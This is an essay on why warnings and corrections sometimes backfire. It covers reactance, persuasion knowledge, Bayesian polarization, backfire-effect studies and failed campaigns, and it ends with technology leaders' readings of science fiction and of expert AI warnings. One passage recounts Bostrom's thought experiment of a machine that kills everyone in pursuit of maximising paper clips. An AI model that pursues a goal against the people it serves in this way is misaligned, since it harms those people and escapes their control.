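*Reactance* is resistance to being told what to think or do. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel they are losing a freedom want to get it back. They may do the forbidden thing, find it more attractive, or turn against whoever forbade it. In an experiment published the same year, Brehm and three colleagues offered students a choice of records, then told some that one record was no longer available. Those students then rated the missing record more highly.

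A warning is different because it gives advice and leaves the reader free to ignore it. Research on advertising comes closer. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers on what happens when advertisers disclose that they have paid for an article or a post. Disclosure made people trust the content less, like the brand less and resist the message more. Nobody had ordered these people to do anything, so their resistance may have been ordinary distrust of advertising. The researchers also compared disclosed advertisements only with undisclosed ones, so a disclosed advertisement may still have helped the brand more than no advertisement would have.

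Brehm's theory also implies that only some readers will react against a warning. An engineer who reads that engineers ought to stop working on AI might well feel pressured, while a member of the public who reads that governments ought to restrict AI companies loses no freedom.

### Guessing why the speaker is speaking

Audiences also ask what a speaker hopes to gain. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, complained that theories of persuasion had ignored how much ordinary people know about persuasion. People learn what sellers want, which tactics sellers use and how to respond, and they use that knowledge to judge both the product and the seller. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as people's familiarity with common marketing tactics and their assumptions about marketers' goals.

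When someone recognises part of a message as a tactic, its meaning changes for them. A compliment from a shop assistant, for example, becomes part of the sales pitch. Unlike biased assimilation, this can reverse the meaning of a warning. If a cinema announces that a film is too frightening for most people, nearly everyone takes this as a recommendation. Some critics read experts' warnings about AI the same way.

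The meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) reports that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them usually judge the marketer's actions less favourably, but that results vary considerably between studies. Most of this research is about shoppers and companies, so it may not apply to a scientist with nothing to sell.

People can also be wrong about motives. *Lay Theories of Manipulation* (Khon, Johnson and Hang, 2020) reports five studies in which people with a strong need to make sense of their surroundings detected persuasion both where it existed and where it did not. People who were good at making sense of things, not just keen to, had more accurate beliefs. A reader's confidence that a warning is a trick is therefore poor evidence that it is one.

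### When a reversal is reasonable

A reader can understand a warning, reason correctly and still end up less worried than before, although the explanations above can make such a reader sound careless or biased. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Under the rule, belief in a claim should rise if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and fall if the evidence is more likely when the claim is false.

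*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) illustrates how two people can apply this rule to the same evidence and move in opposite directions. Alice and Bob see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is. Both have reasoned well, although one of them is wrong about who is playing white.

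Jern and colleagues prove that if evidence depends only on whether a claim is true, and two people agree on how, the evidence must move them both in the same direction, however different their starting beliefs. They can move in opposite directions when something else also affects the evidence and they hold different beliefs about it. In the chess game, that is who has the white pieces, and with a warning it can be the speaker's motive.

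The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from any study. Two readers both think there is a 30 per cent chance that a product is dangerous, and then they hear a warning about it. They agree that the warning comes either from a sincere source or from a promoter, and they agree on how each would behave:

- A sincere source gives a warning with probability 0.9 if the product is dangerous and 0.1 if it is not.
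- A promoter gives a warning with probability 0.3 if the product is dangerous and 0.8 if it is not, in order to distract buyers from how weak the product is.

The two readers disagree only about whether the source is sincere. The trusting reader puts the chance at 80 per cent and the suspicious reader puts it at 10 per cent. Each works out how likely the warning would be if the product were dangerous and if it were not, then multiplies those likelihoods by the starting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7.

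| | Trusting reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the product is dangerous | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 |
| Chance of a warning if it is not | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73 |
| Product dangerous, and a warning | 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.234 | 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108 |
| Product not dangerous, and a warning | 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.168 | 0.7 × 0.73 = 0.511 |
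| Belief that it is dangerous, after the warning | 0.234 ÷ 0.402 ≈ 58% | 0.108 ÷ 0.619 ≈ 17% |

The trusting reader's estimate rises from 30 per cent to about 58 per cent, while the suspicious reader's falls to about 17 per cent. The fall comes from the assumption that a promoter is more likely to give a warning when the product is harmless. Distrust alone would not cause it. If a promoter gave warnings half the time whether or not the product was dangerous, the suspicious reader's estimate would still rise slightly, to about 33 per cent. To reverse a warning rationally, a reader must believe that this kind of speaker warns more often when the product is harmless, and must think it fairly likely that the speaker is of this kind. With the numbers in the table, the warning makes a reader less worried only if they put the chance that the speaker is sincere below about 38 per cent.

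The suspicious reader understands that the warning calls the product dangerous but does not believe it, so the warning backfires without being misread. Whether the reader is right depends on whether the source is a promoter and whether promoters behave as the reader assumes. The arithmetic cannot settle either question.

Jern and colleagues apply the same reasoning to earlier experiments. In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was not. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and judged a plant safe if it contained them, while opponents may have thought that a safe plant would not break down at all. A writer who describes a narrow escape as a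 warning could therefore reassure some readers and worry others.

Jern and colleagues also reconsider the death-penalty study. Lord's team accepted that it is sensible to doubt a study with a surprising result, as most people would doubt a report of a herbal cure for cancer. But they objected to people then using the evidence they had discounted to strengthen the belief that made them discount it. Jern and colleagues reply that this can be correct, because if two results conflict and one is probably a fluke, the other deserves more weight. They do not claim that the Stanford students reasoned this way, only that the study cannot rule it out.

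Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way by giving 417 people online a fictional medical case. Participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, made a diagnosis and then received two contradictory test results. The correct response for one group was to become more certain of their diagnosis, while the tests should have made no difference to a control group. When participants also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent of the first group became more certain, compared with 22 per cent of the control group. But without that question, the most common response was to become less certain. The researchers call these results "qualified support" for their account.

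In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 people. They found a similar difference, 45 per cent against 31 per cent, but the average participant's confidence rose no more than in the control group. In a second study, with 1,206 people, they gave half the participants a reason to dislike one of the answers, namely that it would raise their taxes. A mathematical model that included this motive predicted people's answers less well than one that left it out. The best model assumed that people consider only about two possibilities at a time. People evidently can polarise for good reasons, but in these experiments they polarised less than a perfect reasoner would.

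A deeper objection, from the philosopher Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization*, is that people who follow the standard Bayesian rules cannot expect their own beliefs to move in a particular direction. If they expected a shift, they should have made it already. The suspicious reader, for example, starts at 30 per cent and sees about a 62 per cent chance of hearing a warning, which would lower their belief to 17 per cent. Silence would therefore have to *raise* it to about 50 per cent, to keep the average at 30 per cent. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that real opinions often do move predictably, as when people sort themselves into ideological groups. He thinks polarisation can still be rational, but not for the reasons Jern and colleagues give.

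We can use the objection to check whether someone has good reasons for reversing a warning. A critic who treats an expert's warning as a sign that a technology is harmless ought to be more worried when experts are silent. If silence also reassures the critic, no evidence of this kind could have changed their mind. Jern and colleagues describe this pattern as plainly irrational, and compare it to a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whichever colour comes up.

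### What each explanation predicts

If readers reverse a message because it is ambiguous, a clear signal of its intent should help. A satirist could step out of character, or a scenario could open with a statement of what it is meant to show. Such signals should do little for readers engaged in biased assimilation, because they already know what the message means. They need better evidence, and Guess and Coppock's results suggest that it would move them, even if they complain about its quality.

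A writer who worries that the audience will identify with the bad example could give them someone else to root for, or make him suffer the consequences of his behaviour. Making him repulsive is riskier, as the case of Mr Biggott suggests. If the problem is that the depiction makes power attractive, the harm should appear in the same scenes as the power, and not just at the end, where an excited viewer can ignore it.

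Reactance theory predicts that readers will resist a warning less if it gives them reasons and choices instead of orders. But the plainest way to remove doubt about a story's moral is to tell people what to think. To reduce both resistance and ambiguity, a writer would have to make the warning's meaning clear and leave the decision to the reader.

Persuasion knowledge and the Bayesian account both predict that the speaker matters more than the wording. A suspicious reader should take a warning more seriously from someone who loses by giving it, such as an employee who resigns or a company that withdraws its own product. Eisend and colleagues' results suggest that admitting to a financial interest, even if it is honest, will reduce the speaker's credibility somewhat. Repeating the warning could make a suspicious reader believe it even less. If the reader in the example heard it again from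 the same source and counted it as fresh evidence, their belief that the product was dangerous would fall from 17 per cent to about 11 per cent.

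## How often does a message push people the other way?

When researchers measure what people believe after reading a message, they seldom find that it has moved them away from its position, even though a third of the men who discussed the Mr Biggott cartoons with interviewers gave a boomerang interpretation. Many people in the 2010s thought messages often backfired, mainly because of two small experiments on American students.

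### The original experiments

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, tested whether newspapers could correct false beliefs by printing the facts beside a politician's misleading claim. In autumn 2005, they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the Midwest an invented news story about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, which found that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active programme to make them. All the students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had such weapons but Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them just before US forces arrived.

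Among conservatives, 32 per cent of those who read the plain story agreed with the statement, compared with 64 per cent of those who read the correction. Among everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22 to 13 per cent. Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' response a "backfire effect". They suggested that people who mentally argue hard against unwelcome information can end up with more reasons for their old opinion than they started with.

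The following spring, they ran more experiments with 197 students. A correction to Bush's claim that his tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired among conservatives, whose agreement with the claim rose from 36 to 67 per cent. A correction to the claim that Bush had banned stem-cell research failed to persuade liberals but did not backfire. In a new version of the weapons experiment, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons had existed, the opposite of the earlier result. Counting an experiment that appears only in a footnote, two of the five corrections backfired.

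The first result came from only 33 conservatives, so a few different answers would have changed it considerably. The statement they rated may also have contributed to the result. A student who accepted that nobody had found any weapons, but still thought Iraq had possessed them, could sensibly conclude that Saddam had hidden them. Nyhan and Reifler used a simpler statement the second time, which they mention as one possible reason for the different result. They also suggest that conservatives may have cared less about Iraq by then, or followed the Bush administration in relying less on the weapons to justify the war.

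In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) complains that people soon took an earlier paper on backfire to show that every correction is counterproductive, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last. The earlier paper's experiments supported neither conclusion, and Nyhan now considers backfire "extremely rare in practice".

### Larger tests

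*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) was the largest attempt to repeat the finding. In five experiments, Wood and Porter showed more than 10,100 people misleading statements by American politicians, with or without a correction, on 52 issues chosen because they divide left from right. They found no correction that backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved the accuracy of liberals' beliefs on 85 per cent of issues, moderates' on 96 per cent and conservatives' on 83 per cent. Guess and Coppock mention that an earlier version covered 36 issues and found backfire on one.

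Politics still made some difference. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that people were "extra happy" to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. In a later study with Nyhan and Reifler, they found that correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate, whichever presidential candidate they supported.

Wood and Porter tested beliefs about facts. Guess and Coppock also asked for opinions about policy, where one might expect more resistance. They ran three experiments, on gun control with 2,122 people, the minimum wage with 1,169 and the death penalty with 686. The last two figures are from *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which changes none of the conclusions. Each experiment first recorded people's opinions, then randomly assigned the participants to different evidence or arguments.

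The gun-control experiment took place about ten days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. When supporters of stricter gun laws read that such laws do not work, their support fell by about eight percentage points, from 93 per cent, though their views on specific gun policies hardly changed. If backfire were common, they should have become more determined. In the minimum-wage experiment, people who already wanted a higher minimum wage watched two videos arguing against an increase. They then proposed a figure about $1.70 an hour lower than similar people who had watched one video on each side.

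Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects across the three experiments, separately for supporters and opponents. Twenty-three were in the direction of the evidence, and the other was close to zero. Only eleven were statistically significant, so many of the shifts were small or uncertain. When the researchers questioned people again at least ten days after the minimum-wage and death-penalty experiments, the effects had shrunk but not reversed.

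These averages could hide a minority who moved the other way. Researchers can't see how a person who read the message would have answered without it, so they can only compare groups. Guess and Coppock looked for backfire among strong partisans, people with extreme opinions and people who considered the issue important, and found none. But they accept that their experiments cannot prove it never happens.

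### Parallel persuasion

People can respond to evidence and still disagree. In *parallel persuasion*, opposed groups both move towards the evidence by similar amounts, so they remain about as far apart as before. Coppock later wrote a book about this, *Persuasion in Parallel*.

The death-penalty experiment provides a clear example. People read two invented studies and then rated their belief that the death penalty reduces crime, from 1 (certain that it does not) to 7 (certain that it does). Guess and Coppock's estimates imply these average ratings:

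| | Both studies against deterrence | One study on each side | Both studies for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the death penalty | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Opponents of the death penalty | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Each group's average rises by about one point from the first column to the last. Yet supporters who had read only unfavourable evidence believed in deterrence more than opponents who had read only favourable evidence. Anyone who compared the two groups afterwards, without knowing what each had read, might think the evidence had made no difference.

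Support for the death penalty changed less than belief in deterrence. Supporters' ratings differed by about 0.7 points between the two extremes, and opponents' by about 0.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People can also accept a fact but interpret it to suit their politics. Nyhan cites studies in which supporters of both parties corrected their beliefs but disagreed about who was to blame. A sceptic who reads a warning about AI may therefore become more worried and still oppose the policy the author wants.

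### Unreliable questions

Part of the early evidence for backfire may have come from how researchers measured belief. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviewed the published experiments and found backfire in 37 per cent of the measures that used a single question, but in only 8 per cent of those that combined several. Answers to a single question vary for trivial reasons, such as a careless click or a different understanding of a word, and combining several questions evens out some of this variation.

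Random variation can look like backfire when researchers compare the same people before and after a correction. Someone who rates a false claim at 1 out of 10 has almost no room to go lower. If they rate it at 3 a few weeks later, they may seem to have reacted against the correction, even if they would have given the same answer without one. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It cannot explain Nyhan and Reifler's results, because they questioned each student only once and compared randomly assigned groups. But their small groups and single questions made chance differences more likely.

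Researchers have also usually found political backfire only in subgroups, and the subgroups differ from study to study. Swire-Thompson and colleagues list Republicans who were very interested in politics, parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, and supporters of the politician Sarah Palin who knew a lot about politics. Anyone who divides an audience in enough ways will eventually find a group that appears to have moved in the opposite direction from the message.

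*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, that directly tested the importance of reliability. The participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10. Some claims were about serious matters, such as the causes of the gender pay gap, and others were trivial, such as the claim that Marmite is mostly meat. About half the participants then read corrections, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

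None of the 21 claims backfired more among people who had read the corrections than among those who had not. Claims seemed to backfire more often when the uncorrected group had answered them less consistently, with correlations between consistency and backfire of −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. Neither how important people considered a claim nor how firmly they had believed it predicted backfire. This is evidence against the theory that people defend the beliefs they care about most by believing them more strongly.

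Other researchers repeated an experiment in which correcting myths about vaccines had seemed to backfire, and they too could not reproduce the effect. Their paper, *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, measured each belief with several questions before the correction, immediately afterwards and a week later.

Small reversals still occur. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) tested short videos that taught people to recognise manipulative techniques. The videos made some viewers less confident that they could detect manipulation and more willing to share certain manipulative posts. The researchers describe these effects as typically small and dependent on context. A study that asked viewers only whether they could recognise the techniques would have missed the change in their willingness to share.

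### Campaigns that did harm

The US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign between 1998 and 2004. Congress required an evaluation, which *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) summarises. Interviewers visited a nationally representative sample of 8,117 young people aged 9 to 18, then returned up to three times. They played recent advertisements and asked how often the young people remembered seeing or hearing each one. Typical respondents remembered two or three anti-drug advertisements a week.

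People who did not use marijuana and remembered more advertisements at one interview tended to be less determined to avoid the drug at the next. Of those who had seen fewer than four advertisements a month, 82.3 per cent later said they would definitely avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4 per cent of those who had seen twelve or more. Between the third and fourth rounds of interviews, those who had seen more advertisements were also slightly more likely to start using it.

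Nobody assigned these young people to see more or fewer advertisements, so those who remembered many may have differed from the others in other ways. The evaluators adjusted for many such differences and for earlier answers, but Hornik and Jacobsohn still call the evidence of harm tentative. The evidence that the campaign failed to reduce marijuana use is stronger.

One suggested explanation is that the advertisements made drug use seem common. A teenager could understand that the government wanted them to avoid marijuana and still infer that many others were smoking it, because a government would be unlikely to spend a billion dollars fighting a rare habit. Orwin, Cadell and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign*, found some support for this explanation. Through most of the campaign, greater exposure preceded weaker anti-drug norms and unfavourable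 changes in how young people perceived other children's marijuana use. According to ABC News' *Study: Anti-Drug Ads Haven't Worked*, the evaluators' journal article added that young people who came to think their peers used marijuana were more likely to start. A warning that describes AI companies racing one another could have the same weakness, because each company could infer from it that its rivals are not holding back.

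The young people generally liked the advertisements, so their approval didn't show whether the campaign was working. Its organisers switched in 2002 to advertisements about the harm marijuana does, partly because early results were disappointing. Orwin and colleagues found no sign that the switch helped, and it may have led more young people to start using marijuana. The campaign did better with parents, who talked to their children about drugs more, but this seemed to have little effect on the children.

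Later work suggests that anti-drug advertising need not do harm, and that its effect depends on the message. Drug Policy Facts quotes Michael Slater and colleagues, who studied a rebranded version of the campaign that linked avoiding marijuana with independence and ambition. Young people who reported seeing more of it were less likely to start using the drug. This evidence, too, relies on people's memory rather than a randomised trial.

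Anti-smoking campaigns show a similar contrast. In *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) found that young people who remembered a tobacco-industry campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", became more likely to say they would smoke soon, but not more likely to start. Those who remembered the rival "truth" campaign were less likely to do either. One of the researchers worked for the American Legacy Foundation, which ran "truth".

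The evidence of harm is stronger for Scared Straight, an American programme that took teenagers into prisons, where inmates described life inside to frighten them out of crime. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed nine trials in which researchers chose, at random or nearly so, which of nearly 1,000 young people would visit a prison. They combined the seven trials with usable figures and found that the odds of offending afterwards were about 1.7 times as high for those who went. If 30 out of 100 young people would have offended without a visit, that ratio implies that about 42 would offend after one.

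The trials show that the visits increased crime, but they do not show why. The teenagers may have wanted to prove they were not afraid, admired the inmates, or influenced one another on the way. A prison visit involves much more than hearing a message, so the result does not show that a frightening article or film would have a similar effect.

In 2009, Sahara Byrne and Philip Solomon Hart brought together research on boomerang effects and proposed two general ways they arise. An audience may respond to something the message's makers did not mean to emphasise, as teenagers may have done when they inferred that marijuana was common. Or it may notice the intended point and react against it, for example because it resents the pressure. They drew on studies that had reported boomerang effects, so their framework helps to explain how a message might do harm but cannot show how often that happens.

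Experiments on corrections could easily miss harm of the first kind, because they usually measure belief in one particular claim soon after a single reading. The anti-drug evaluation surveyed people over years about their intentions, their behaviour and what they thought their friends were doing. Telling people that a drug is dangerous may convince them of the danger and still make them more likely to try it, if it also convinces them that everyone else has tried it.

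### Why misreading is common and backfire is rare

The satire studies mainly measured how people interpreted a message, while the persuasion experiments measured beliefs and attitudes, so their findings do not contradict each other. The messages also differed in clarity. Swire-Thompson and colleagues' corrections repeated each false claim and then stated "This is false", whereas Stephen Colbert never gave his viewers such a label. The response to plain corrections therefore does not show that people rarely take ambiguous satire to mean the opposite of what was intended.

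Even a plain denial can be ambiguous if people can't see the reason for it. A café sign saying the soup contains no glass would worry customers. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* suggests a similar explanation for an earlier experiment by Autry and Duarte, in which standalone corrections backfired. It suggests those corrections may have been odd enough to break the ordinary rules of conversation, but it did not test this directly.

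Finally, people in experiments read what the researcher gives them. Elsewhere they can ignore a message, and the people who most need a correction often never see it. Before the 2016 US election, according to Nyhan, only 3 per cent of Americans who visited an untrustworthy website and read an article there that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check. Guess and Coppock add that evidence might divide people more in a public argument where each side routinely insults the other than in a calm online survey, but they leave that for others to test.

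Nyhan thinks false beliefs last mainly because corrections fail to reach believers or lose their effect, while politicians and the media keep repeating the original claim. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he had been born in the United States. By 2012, that number had fallen back to its earlier level.

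## How have the people who build and govern AI used warnings about it?

The experiments on corrections averaged the answers of hundreds or thousands of people. We can infer little from an average about readers who run AI companies or governments, any one of whom can start a laboratory or sign an order. No experiment covers them, so the evidence is what they have said in interviews, posts and private emails.

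### The Torment Nexus

In late October 2021, Facebook renamed itself Meta and presented plans for a "metaverse", a shared virtual world. Less than two weeks later, the writer and game designer Alex Blechman posted a joke on Twitter (Know Your Meme's *Torment Nexus* dates it to 8 November). In it, a science-fiction author explains that the Torment Nexus in their book was a cautionary tale. A technology company then announces, "At long last, we have created the Torment Nexus", and credits the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. People have since applied the phrase to real products, such as Netflix's reality show based on *Squid Game*, a drama about the exploitation of poor people.

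The company in the joke ignored a message it can't have found ambiguous, since the message is the title. Critics who quote the joke usually accuse technologists of misreading, which is a different fault and needs different evidence.

The novelist Charles Stross makes that accusation in a Scientific American article, *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*. He calls the joke "a worryingly accurate summary" of Silicon Valley and mentions Elon Musk's plan to colonise Mars, Jeff Bezos's plan to build habitats in orbit, Peter Thiel's funding of life extension and Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse. In a talk quoted by Willison (2023), Stross said that such men had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s, which are set in high-tech, mostly miserable cities, and "mistook a dystopia for a road map".

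In Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*, the economist Noah Smith replies that hardly any of these examples come from warnings. Novelists usually treat the settlement of space as an achievement. Musk has also cited a hopeful model. According to Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026), he told the US Secretary of War that he wanted "to make Star Trek real". Smith also noticed Stross's second argument, that these men absorbed the elitist, racist and colonial assumptions that filled the science fiction they grew up on. If so, they understood those books correctly. They may also have held those opinions already and chosen novels to match.

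The historian Jill Lepore thinks technology leaders miss what their favourite stories are about. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she cites the writer Ted Chiang on a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. In it, a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible kills everyone because people get in the way. Chiang observed that modern corporations already pursue a single goal just as ruthlessly. An executive who fears the machine but not the company has missed the resemblance, much as readers of the Mr Biggott cartoons failed to recognise themselves. But Bostrom's example was about machines, so that executive has not misread Bostrom.

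Lepore adds that these men read Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov and never Octavia Butler or Ursula Le Guin. But *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) points out that Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg and the heads of two AI companies have all praised the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, a socialist. The Culture is a society without money or work, run by superintelligent machines. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the series "the best picture" of a future after human-level AI.

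Boucher and McAvan do think this is a misreading, but of a utopia rather than a warning. The Culture has a secret service, Special Circumstances, which manipulates and sabotages less enlightened civilisations for their own good. They argue that Banks meant readers to find this troubling, and that technology leaders who miss the irony can use the novels to justify disruption now for the sake of abundance later. They don't believe that these leaders are simply trying to turn fiction into fact. They also accept that Banks clearly preferred the Culture to its enemies, so a reader who wants to live there agrees with him on that point. Their evidence of how the leaders read Banks consists of brief public tributes and the names of companies and rockets. Patricia Kendall's interviewers had more to go on, because they talked to each man for at least an hour before deciding what he thought of Mr Biggott.

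In *How not to misread science fiction*, Newitz accuses Thiel of overlooking the point of *The Lord of the Rings* when he co-founded Palantir, a data and surveillance company named after Tolkien's "seeing stones". Newitz describes the stones as driving their users to evil and madness. In Tolkien's story, though, their makers meant them for honest communication. They became dangerous after the villain Sauron obtained one, and the hero Aragorn succeeds in using another against him. A founder could have chosen the name with either the honest or the harmful use in mind.

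### *Her* and *Snow Crash*

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is about a lonely man who falls in love with an AI system, voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named it his favourite science-fiction film at a conference in September 2023. According to BGR, he called it "incredibly prophetic" about people using AI by talking to it, and said it had "more than a little bit inspired us". He added that most films had depicted a future in which robots shoot people.

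In May 2024, shortly after OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, Altman posted one word, "her". Laptop Mag's *Sam Altman's GPT-4o joke is perfect for all the wrong reasons* also quotes his blog, where he wrote that the new model "feels like AI from the movies". Many people thought one of ChatGPT's voices, Sky, sounded like Johansson. *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT* (Jones, 2024) reports that OpenAI replied that Sky was another actress speaking naturally, but withdrew the voice anyway. Fortune (2024) reports that Johansson then revealed Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT.

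BGR observed that *Her*, Altman's favourite film, ends with the man realising that his romance was a fantasy and that he must return to the real world. But Jonze did not present the film as a warning. When a set designer asked whether it took place in a dystopia or a utopia, he chose utopia, though in TIME's *Spike Jonze* he described it as one "full of isolation and loneliness". Grantland's *Spike Jonze Would Like You to Know 'Her' Is NOT About Technology* describes a BBC interview in which he insisted that the film was about intimacy and was not a commentary on technology and society, a claim the article treats as a little naive. Viewers may still find a warning that Jonze did not intend, but judged by his stated intention, Altman did not reverse the film's message. He admired how the characters talk to computers and left out how lonely they are. The dispute over Sky was about whether OpenAI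 had copied an actress's voice without her consent, which matters whether or not the film is a warning.

The metaverse in Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992) is part of a more obviously bad future. A magnate controls access to it and releases a virus that crashes people's brains, leaving them unable to speak or understand language. Newitz said in WNYC Studios' *The Science Fiction Origins of the Metaverse* that Meta seemed to have forgotten this part.

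Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that fiction inspired his plans for virtual reality. Chirinos (2022), in *Mark Zuckerberg defies haters of the Metaverse*, quotes him as saying that nobody has to be in "some kind of dystopian situation" to want to be present with a person far away. The remark was not specifically about *Snow Crash*, but it suggests he knew that novelists tend to put virtual worlds in miserable societies, and thought that people in happier societies might enjoy them too.

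Stephenson's own opinion was similar. He told NAB Amplify that the metaverse was "part of this dystopian world" but only an entertainment medium, and "not inherently bad". In Axios' *"Metaverse" creator reacts to Facebook name change* (2021), he called it flattering when readers spend their own time and money building things like those in his books. He co-founded a company, Lamina1, to help build a metaverse that no single firm would control. He disliked the business model of social media, which looks free but makes its money from users' clicks and data, as he explained in GamesBeat's *Why Neal Stephenson is trying to make the open metaverse* (2022). So Zuckerberg's critics have a stronger case when they object to one company owning the metaverse than when they treat the metaverse itself as the thing Stephenson warned against. Meta has since abandoned the project, after spending a reported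 $80 billion, according to Graphomane's *My Prodigal Brainchild*.

Stephenson told Axios that an author has to make an invention plausible to convince technically minded readers, and that "if it's plausible enough, it can be implemented". This is awkward for anyone writing a warning, because a warning needs detail to frighten readers, and that detail may give one of them an idea. Even so, readers rarely follow the details. After he described an interactive teaching book in *The Diamond Age*, several people wrote to tell him they were building it, but one was working on nanotechnology, another on digital paper and a third on educational software.

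### Testing the argument

Critics find these cases by starting with a product and looking for a story that resembles it, and there are so many dystopias that they will nearly always find one. A researcher could test the pattern more fairly by listing the inventions in samples of old dystopias and old hopeful novels, then counting how many from each list companies later tried to build. Even this would miss inventions that a story persuaded people not to build. Smith thinks AI developers are trying to avoid building the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films, in which case they took those stories much as intended.

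A reader can also understand a dystopia and still build the device in it. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. The following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes such bombs possible. He later recalled that he had kept his patent secret because he knew from Wells what it would mean. In 1939, afraid that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, he helped write the letter from Albert Einstein that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of one. Szilard still saw the bomb as a danger, but he thought it would be worse if only Hitler had one.

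Some inventions that alarmed people turned out well. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) opens in a factory where the state grows babies in bottles, and opponents of in vitro fertilisation invoked the novel in the 1970s. Doctors have since used it to help parents have more than ten million children. Huxley was worried about a state that manufactures people to fit their jobs, and the success of fertility treatment doesn't refute him. But a doctor who read the novel and went into fertility research may still have understood its point.

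The clearest reversal Smith mentions comes from finance. Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* (1989), a memoir of bond trading, to describe the industry's excesses. In *The Big Short* (2010), he said he had hoped a bright student might read it and decide against Wall Street. Instead, students treated it as a how-to manual and wrote to ask him for more tips. Both Lewis and these readers said what they wanted from the book, though Lewis did so only afterwards. He could not know what share of his readers these students were, because those who had lost interest in banking had no reason to write to him.

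### Expert warnings and the founding of AI companies

The founders of the leading AI companies knew some of the people who were warning about AI, so their links to these warnings are easier to document than their links to novels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. At first he wanted to build superhuman AI as soon as possible. He then became convinced that it would be disastrous unless its makers first worked out how to give it safe goals, but for years afterwards the institute hoped to build a safe version itself. A reader of his early work could reasonably have concluded that careful people ought to build AI before careless ones did.

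Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind, spoke at the institute's annual conference in 2010. Cade Metz describes in *Genius Makers* (2021) how Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, who had been funding the institute and became one of DeepMind's first investors. Hassabis and Legg already had their own plan to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. Legg was also worried about it, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". The introduction helped them raise money, though they might have raised it elsewhere, perhaps later or on worse terms.

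OpenAI's founders left a clearer record of how they responded to warnings. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a machine far smarter than people could become too powerful to stop and might pursue goals fatal to them. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. A month later, Altman recommended the book on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

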